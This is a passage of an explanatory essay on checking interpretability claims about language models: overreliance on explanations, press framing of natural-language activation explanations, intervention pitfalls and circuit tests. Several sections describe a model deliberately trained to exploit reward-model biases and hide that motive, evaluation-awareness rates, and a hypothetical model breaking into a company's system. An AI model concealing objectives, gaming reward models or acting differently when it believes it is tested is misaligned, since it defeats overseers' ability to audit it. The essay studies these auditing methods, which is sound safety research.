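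A false explanation can also mislead readers more than a wrong answer alone. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had a language model write honest and deceptive explanations of whether news headlines were true. The deceptive ones changed people's beliefs more than the honest ones did, and strengthened belief in false headlines more than an incorrect label without an explanation did. Explanations with invalid logic were less convincing, so readers were not accepting every explanation they saw. But readers can check an argument's logic without being able to check its facts, and an NLA explanation that gives the wrong real name for a singer has no logical flaw for them to notice.

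These experiments tested arguments for an answer or descriptions of attribution scores. A sentence about a model's internal states may persuade people more, because it seems to come from direct observation, or less, because it is unfamiliar. Most readers would also find it harder to check than a film review or a logic question.

### What reduces overreliance

Explanations lowered trust in a bad model in one of the best-known user studies on the subject. The study appears in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced the attribution method LIME. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies on pictures chosen so that all the wolves, and none of the huskies, were in snow. The classifier learned to detect snow. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken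 a machine learning course.

At first, ten of the 27 students trusted the model. After they saw heatmaps of which parts of each picture it relied on, only three did. The number who mentioned snow as something the model might be using rose from 12 to 25. The same students answered before and after, so some may have changed their minds because they thought about the question for longer or guessed what the researchers wanted. Still, it is hard to explain why so many more named the correct cause without the heatmaps.

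The clinicians also saw highlights in irrelevant places, but their accuracy barely improved. Several differences could explain this. Snow is easier to recognise in a picture than low bone density is to interpret in an X-ray. The students knew how models can go wrong, and the researchers asked them to judge the model itself. The clinicians were diagnosing a patient and had to think of questioning the model on their own. Knowing how machine learning fails may matter more here than knowing the subject, but no experiment described so far compared the two directly.

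Whether explanations reduce overreliance also depends on how much easier they make it to check the AI's advice. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. They reasoned that people decide whether to check advice by weighing the effort against the benefit. A hard maze takes a long time to solve alone, but following a highlighted path by eye quickly shows whether it runs into a wall. Explanations of this kind reduced overreliance in hard mazes but made little difference in easy ones, where people could check the answer without them. Offering more money for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

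Few accounts of a model's internals are as easy to check as the highlighted path. A reader can take in "the model plans its rhyme" in a second, but checking it requires access to the activations and hours of work. By the same reasoning, readers who can't put in that work will either accept the sentence unchecked or ignore it. An account would be easier to check if it came with a prediction readers could test, such as the answer the model should give to a changed prompt.

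Another approach is to make people think before they accept the AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people who had to replace ingredients in meals to reduce their carbohydrates. Some had to make their own choice first, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing an explanation, and they worked better for people who enjoy effortful thinking. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction may reject the most effective ones.

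Kaur and colleagues came to a similar view after watching data scientists accept charts at a glance. They recommend tools that encourage slower reasoning and allow follow-up questions. The experiments with chat give some reason for caution about follow-up questions, unless the tool answers them with new measurements instead of more persuasive text.

Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, gave experts a way to get such measurements. They interviewed eight machine learning researchers and engineers who were looking for faults in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. In one task, words written on a picture caused the model to misclassify it. In the other, replacing a man with a woman shifted the model's answer towards a lower-status job. Participants first saw a list of features from a sparse autoencoder, ranked by their attribution scores. Then they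 got sliders that changed each feature's activation:

a′ = a × (1 + m)

Here a is the original activation, a′ is the new one and m is the slider's position, from −1 to 1. At −1 the feature is off, and at 1 its activation doubles. If a feature for written text has an activation of 4.3, moving the slider to −1 sets the activation to 0, and the participant can see whether the model now recognises the picture.

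Before the sliders appeared, two participants expressed strong trust in the explanations because the explanations matched what they saw. Afterwards, six based their trust on how the model responded to their changes. Five also mentioned limits without prompting, for example that features might affect each other. All eight corrected both faults, but one fixed the fault involving written words without ever identifying it, so a successful fix doesn't prove that the person understood what was wrong. Only one participant correctly understood what the sliders did to the activations.

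The sliders always came second, so practice may explain part of the change. Both faults were also easy to spot in the pictures. The study shows that experts can come to base their trust on experiments, but it didn't measure whether their trust became more accurate. To measure that, Labarta and colleagues would have had to include some plausible but wrong explanations and count how many participants rejected them.

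### How activations became thoughts

A method's description can affect readers before they see any of its results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced NLAs in a paper whose title includes the phrase "unsupervised explanations of LLM activations". Anthropic titled its announcement "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld traced the wording through press coverage of the method, which included articles by the Japanese site GIGAZINE and the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr.

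| Place | What the method does |
|---|---|
| Title of the paper | Produces explanations of activations |
| Title of the announcement | Turns Claude's thoughts into text |
| GIGAZINE | Converts the thoughts of AI models into language |
| 36Kr | Reveals the actual thoughts of large models |

The phrase "explanation of an activation" allows for the text to be wrong and doesn't specify what an activation contains. "Thoughts" implies that the model has something like a human mental state, and "turning into text" suggests that the method only changes the form of those thoughts, as a transcript does with speech. "Actual" also implies that the text is accurate. By the last row, the wording no longer hints that a second model wrote the text or might have made something up.

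Šekrst and Geld call the technical paper careful and trace the press's phrases to the announcement, not the paper. The two do differ, but the paper also uses mental vocabulary. It describes the model as having a "latent belief" and as being "fixated" on the idea that its user speaks Russian, though it also gives technical readers the means to question these descriptions.

Anthropic also warns in the announcement that explanations can be wrong, and that errors about the model's reasoning are harder to catch than errors about the text. It tries to confirm findings by other methods before fully trusting them. But these warnings come near the end, after a passage that introduces NLAs as a method that "does speak for itself—literally", so readers who stop at the headline or the first examples won't see them.

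The wording also changes within the announcement. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while writing code, "NLA explanations show signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time". This wording is close to the measurement, which counts explanations that refer to a test. In the next sentence, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, NLAs "indicate that Claude is aware it is being evaluated on 26% of problems". The percentage now seems to measure Claude's awareness, although the same count can rise when a conversation is merely about testing.

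Success rates can lose their context in the same way. The announcement describes a test in which an auditor had to discover the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a version of Claude, and reports that NLAs "succeeded in this test". Without access to the training data, an auditor using NLAs found the motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors without NLAs. This is a considerable improvement, and Anthropic publishes the figures and urges caution about them. But someone who remembers only that NLAs can uncover hidden motives is unlikely to realize that the auditor failed at least 85% of the time.

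Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has read about a model's "true thoughts" will treat an NLA explanation as testimony, and the absence of a suspicious explanation as proof of innocence. They also expect some readers to take the text as evidence that the model is conscious. Neither the paper nor the announcement tests these predictions.

An experiment could test whether the way explanations are described changes how much readers trust them. Researchers could give two groups the same NLA explanations, describe them to one group as "generated hypotheses about an activation" and to the other as "the model's thoughts", and ask both which statements they would accept. They could include statements already known to be false, such as invented names, and count how often each group believed them. The NLAs that Anthropic released for open models would suit this well, because Lek and colleagues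 found many false details in their explanations.

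## Which tests can show that an account of a model's reasoning is true?

A test supports an account only if a false account would probably have failed it, so stronger claims need harder tests. A standard language model task called indirect object identification illustrates this. Given "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", a model should continue with "Mary". Researchers have often studied this task in GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million weights.

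| Claim | Test | A pass rules out | A pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location: one attention head matters for "Mary". | Give the head its activation from a sentence with other names. | The head has no effect on this answer. | What the head contributes |
| Content: a feature stands for "Mary". | Predict which new sentences activate it. | The label fits only the examples behind it. | Whether the model uses the feature |
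| Use: the model uses the repetition of "John" to exclude that name. | Change the internal record of which name is repeated, and predict the new answer. | The answer changed because of general damage. | Whether the model normally takes this route |
| Reasoning: the model works out who received the apple. | Use sentences where simpler procedures give other answers, and alter the intermediate steps. | Those simpler procedures | Procedures nobody has thought of |

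### Predicting new cases

The easiest test is to predict what the model will do on text that wasn't used to write the account. The new text must include cases where competing accounts predict different answers. Suppose someone concludes from the apple sentence that the model picks the name that occurs only once. "Mary" is also the first name in that sentence, so the rule "pick the first name" gives the same answer. If every new sentence has the same word order, both rules will be right every time. If half of them begin "When John and Mary", the first-name rule will be right only half the time.

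Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, used an even mix of the two orders, and GPT-2 small ranked the right name higher in every sentence. This rules out the first-name rule, but the model might still pick the name that occurs once. A harder sentence would be "When Mary and John went for a walk, Mary felt hungry, so John gave an apple to", where both names occur twice. A right answer there would still not rule out other shortcuts, such as picking the most recent name other than the giver's.

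Predictions also need a baseline, because an explanation adds something about the model only if it leads to better predictions than the prompt alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested in five settings whether NLA explanations contain information that should be in the activation. In one of these, a classification task, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86% during training. The researchers note that a language model with access to the full input would probably do well on all five tests. The scores are therefore useful for comparing NLAs, but they don't show whether the explanations improve on the prompt.

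An account of a model's reasoning can predict the model's answers well without identifying how it produces them. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model that has memorised the answer and one that first identifies the state as Texas will both answer "Austin", so repeating the question won't show which method a model uses.

### Stating the effect before intervening

Interventions can distinguish between mechanisms that give the same answers, especially if the researcher predicts the exact result beforehand. For example, when Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California, the predicted answer was "Sacramento". A model that named one of the other 49 state capitals at random would have given that answer only about 2% of the time.

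Munigety measured the effect of single attention heads with pairs of sentences that differed only in their names. The procedure copies one head's activation from the original sentence into the run on the altered one and calculates

recovery = (patched − altered) / (original − altered)

Each term is the output score of the original sentence's right answer minus the output score of its wrong answer. If this lead is 4 for the original sentence, −4 for the altered one and 0 after copying, the recovery is 4/8 = 0.5. Copying head 9 in layer 9 gave a recovery of 1.02, slightly more than the whole difference between the two sentences.

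Other heads besides this one also had positive recoveries, and one in layer 10 had a strongly negative recovery, meaning that it pushed against the right answer. Recoveries measured one at a time don't have to add up to 1, so a head's recovery can't be read as its share of the total effect.

### How interventions mislead

A part can matter even if removing it changes nothing, because another part may take over. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) mentions backup components that are normally inactive on a task and start working only when the main one is disturbed. Recordings of the intact model won't reveal such a backup. Researchers can look for it by removing several parts together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Finding no effect from removing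 one part is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

Makelov and colleagues also describe the opposite error, in which an intervention has the predicted effect but works through a route that the model doesn't normally use. This can happen when researchers change an activation along a single direction:

patched B = B + (p_A − p_B) × v

Here A and B are the activations on two prompts, v is a direction of length 1, and p_A and p_B measure how far A and B extend along v. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, with A = (1, 0) and B = (−1, 0). The first number differs between the prompts, but no later part of the model uses it. The second could change the answer, but it is 0 on both prompts.

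A researcher tries the diagonal direction v = (0.71, 0.71). This gives p_A = 0.71 and p_B = −0.71, so the formula adds about (1, 1) to B, giving (0, 1). The second number has gone from 0 to 1, and the model gives the answer for prompt A. The model wasn't using either number to tell the prompts apart, since changing only the first to its value in A would have had no effect, and the second was already the same in both. Yet the test makes it look as though the researcher has found where the model stores the difference between the prompts.

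Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small on the apple task by searching for directions whose replacement changes the answer. The direction seemed to encode the positions of the names, but it was in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the task. They accept that the layer may store the positions in two parts whose effects normally cancel out, but they consider this unlikely because their results suggest that a direction like this exists in every MLP layer between two parts of the model that communicate. They doubt that all those layers store the information.

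They don't reject the technique. They found a direction for the same position information in the model's main stream of activations, and confirmed its role with experiments that measured more than the final answer. The California swap is also less prone to this error, because its features were already active on an ordinary prompt about Oakland.

The same error may affect attempts to find where a model stores facts. Researchers can sometimes change a fact the model reports by editing weights where the fact doesn't appear to be stored. Makelov and colleagues suggest that such an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway, so a successful edit doesn't show where the model stores the fact.

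### Statistical tests for circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned three expectations about circuits into formal tests. A circuit should do the task as well as the whole model, removing it should leave no relevant information in the rest of the model, and it should contain no unnecessary connections.

To test equivalence, they count how often the circuit scores higher than the model on the same input. A perfect stand-in would win about half the time, and they allow a margin of 0.1:

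|P(circuit scores higher) − 1/2| < 0.1

A circuit fails if the data show that the true share is below 40% or above 60%. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the scores of what remains are still statistically related to the full model's scores. The minimality test measures how much a useless connection matters by adding random paths to the circuit, removing one of the added connections and recording the change. One of the circuit's own connections counts as unnecessary if removing it makes no more difference than that.

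The tests covered six circuits from earlier work. Two came from programs that other researchers had compiled into a network, so the right circuit was known.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction: continue a sequence that occurred earlier | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring: name the next variable in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
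| Indirect object: choose "Mary" | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than: choose an end year later than the start year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Although they failed, the indirect-object and greater-than circuits matched the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. But removing about half of the greater-than circuit's connections, or about a fifth of the indirect-object circuit's, had little effect. An account that assigned a role to every connection in these circuits would therefore be wrong about some of them.

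Researchers often cite the damage from removing a circuit as evidence that it matters, but the size of that damage depends partly on what replaces the removed activations. For the indirect-object and greater-than circuits, Shi and colleagues found that removing every connection in the model did less damage than removing the circuit alone. This happened when they substituted activations from a similar sentence, but not when they set activations to zero.

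Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data didn't reveal a clear failure, which could also happen because there were too few examples. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests miss a bad circuit. The tests also don't use the names that researchers give to a circuit's parts, so a circuit could pass all three with every part mislabelled. Passing therefore supports a claim about where in the model a computation happens, but a description of what each part does needs separate evidence.

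### From correlation to cause

Munigety proposes combining such evidence in five stages. Researchers first state their predictions and what would count as success, then extract candidate features, intervene on them, repeat the tests on different text, and finally measure how well the features work as part of a monitoring system. Munigety carried out all five stages on the apple task.

Some features found with a sparse autoencoder responded strongly to particular names. Switching off one of them lowered the right name's lead by about 0.7, compared with an average lead of 3.73. But with fifteen of them switched off, the model still chose the right name in 98% of sentences. The features therefore affect the answer but aren't necessary for it. Those that distinguished names most sharply also tended to affect the answer less (correlation −0.56), so a figure showing only the sharpest features would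 tend to show less important ones.

When Munigety reworded the prompts in the fourth stage, head 9 in layer 9 still had a recovery of 0.96. The features also kept firing much as before, but intervening on them had considerably less effect on the answer. A feature's label can therefore stay accurate on new text even when a claim about how the model uses the feature is no longer true.

For the last stage, Munigety imagined a company whose model drafts replies to customers and gets the name wrong in 2% of cases. Each missed error costs $50 and each false alarm $0.42. Without a monitor, the errors in 1,000 replies would cost 20 × $50 = $1,000. With the best monitor based on the features, the expected cost was $8.96. The saving depends on the assumed prices and error rate. A monitor can also detect errors well without showing how the model chooses a name.

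All of these results come from one small model and a task whose circuit researchers already knew. Munigety suggests that real language models typically have features that contribute to an answer without being necessary for it, but confirming this would require similar studies of other models.

### Models with a planted behaviour

Researchers usually don't know the right explanation of a model's behaviour. To test a method anyway, they can train a model to have a particular hidden motive and check whether others can find it. This tests how often the method gives correct accounts, but it doesn't show whether one account of an ordinary model is correct.

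Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise of this kind, in which teams investigated a model without knowing its objective. Three of the four teams found it, using techniques that included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a similar task to an AI agent. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained partly on documents about an invented University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide this.

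The auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the cause of the target's odd habits. It succeeded only if its report showed that the target had knowledge of the biases as a documented phenomenon, so noticing a habit such as adding chocolate to recipes was not enough. According to Anthropic, NLAs raised the auditor's success rate on this test from under 3% to between 12% and 15% when it had no access to training data. In a typical success, the auditor got the target to add chocolate to a recipe and found NLA explanations that described this as a known reward-model bias.

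NLAs also raised the success rate when auditors could search all the training data, but not when they could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented paper. Auditors with only the pretraining text quickly found the paper by searching for "reward model". They did better than auditors with all the data, who mostly searched the later stages of training because they expected the fault to be there. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help under any of these conditions, and NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that auditors found.

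Because the right answer is known, a plausible but wrong account fails the test. The low success rate without NLAs also shows that the answer is hard to guess. But the researchers trained the NLA on a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias, an advantage that a real auditor would lack. NLAs for a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not the reward model.

A win also doesn't prove that the words came from the activation. The verbaliser began as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the invented paper. This doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to find the motive, but it does matter for the claim that the target was representing the biases at that moment.

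Repeating the audit would help to a degree. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 75% chance of including at least one success (1 − 0.87¹⁰). But the auditor would then have ten reports, most of them wrong, and would need another way to find the right one. A motive that arose in ordinary training might be even harder to identify, because there may be no document that names it.

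### What to report, and what it costs

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state which questions an explanation should answer, report how much it leaves unexplained and how uncertain it is, and compare it with explicit alternatives, including randomised controls.

Researchers can publish a random sample of cases beside the ones they chose, so readers can see how typical the chosen ones are. The main obstacle is labour. At one to two hours per attribution graph, annotating 50 random prompts by hand takes 50 to 100 hours, and many of the graphs will be dull or unreadable. For NLAs the obstacle is computing time, because each activation requires about 500 tokens of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

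Researchers can also report how often their method failed. They have to define failure before they start, and their method will look worse than those of competitors who publish only successes. A small sample leaves much uncertainty. If an account holds in all of 20 random cases, its true failure rate could still be 14%, because an account with that rate would hold in all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

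Registering predictions beforehand prevents researchers from adjusting an account to fit the result, but only if some results would count against the prediction. Munigety registered that the name features might be necessary, contribute to the answer, or have no effect, and one of these was almost bound to be true. Registration also takes time and suits exploration badly, because exploration can turn up things researchers didn't expect, such as the rhyme planning that surprised Lindsey and colleagues. A sensible compromise is to explore first, then register a prediction for new prompts.

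The last habit is to write a description from one set of data and test it on another. If a feature fires in one passage in 100,000, finding 20 passages for writing the description and 20 for testing it means searching about four million. The same rule applies to automated graders. In the NLA audit, two researchers adjusted the grading instructions until Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with their own grades on 22 reports, then left the instructions unchanged for all the runs. Leaving them unchanged was good practice, but agreement on those 22 reports probably overstates the grader's accuracy. A second set of hand-graded reports would take more reading but give a fairer estimate.

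### Useful leads or full understanding

Few accounts will ever go through all these tests, and some researchers think they don't need to. They consider an account good enough if it leads to a discovery that people can confirm by other means, as when the NLA explanations of the Russian replies led researchers to find faulty training data.

Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. Part of the reason is that newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so reading a model's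 text may no longer be enough to catch misbehaviour.

Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving practical problems and measuring progress by experiment. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gives the example of steering a model so that it doesn't think it is being tested. Researchers can measure whether this works even if nobody can fully explain the mechanism.

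*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a theoretical argument for the change. It links the older aim to the belief that a network has one true explanation, and objects that several incompatible explanations often fit the same evidence. It proposes judging an explanation by how well it supports prediction and control on a stated set of questions.

Cammarata is more hopeful about full understanding, arguing that most neurons have one main function. If so, researchers can study the network directly, with AI agents running many of the experiments. A complete account would also answer questions nobody had thought to ask. This matters for safety because a search for leads can find a hidden motive but can't show that there is none.

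The practical approach works best when a lead is quick to check and a wrong one does little harm. An engineer can spend an afternoon searching the training data and stop if nothing turns up. But Lindsey's list of needs also includes explaining the causes of misbehaviour to the public. If a developer announces that its model broke into a real company's system because it "believed" it was in a simulation, people will treat this as a finding. It is a claim about the model's reasoning, so the developer should be able to show that changing the supposed belief changes the behaviour, and that simpler explanations predict different results.
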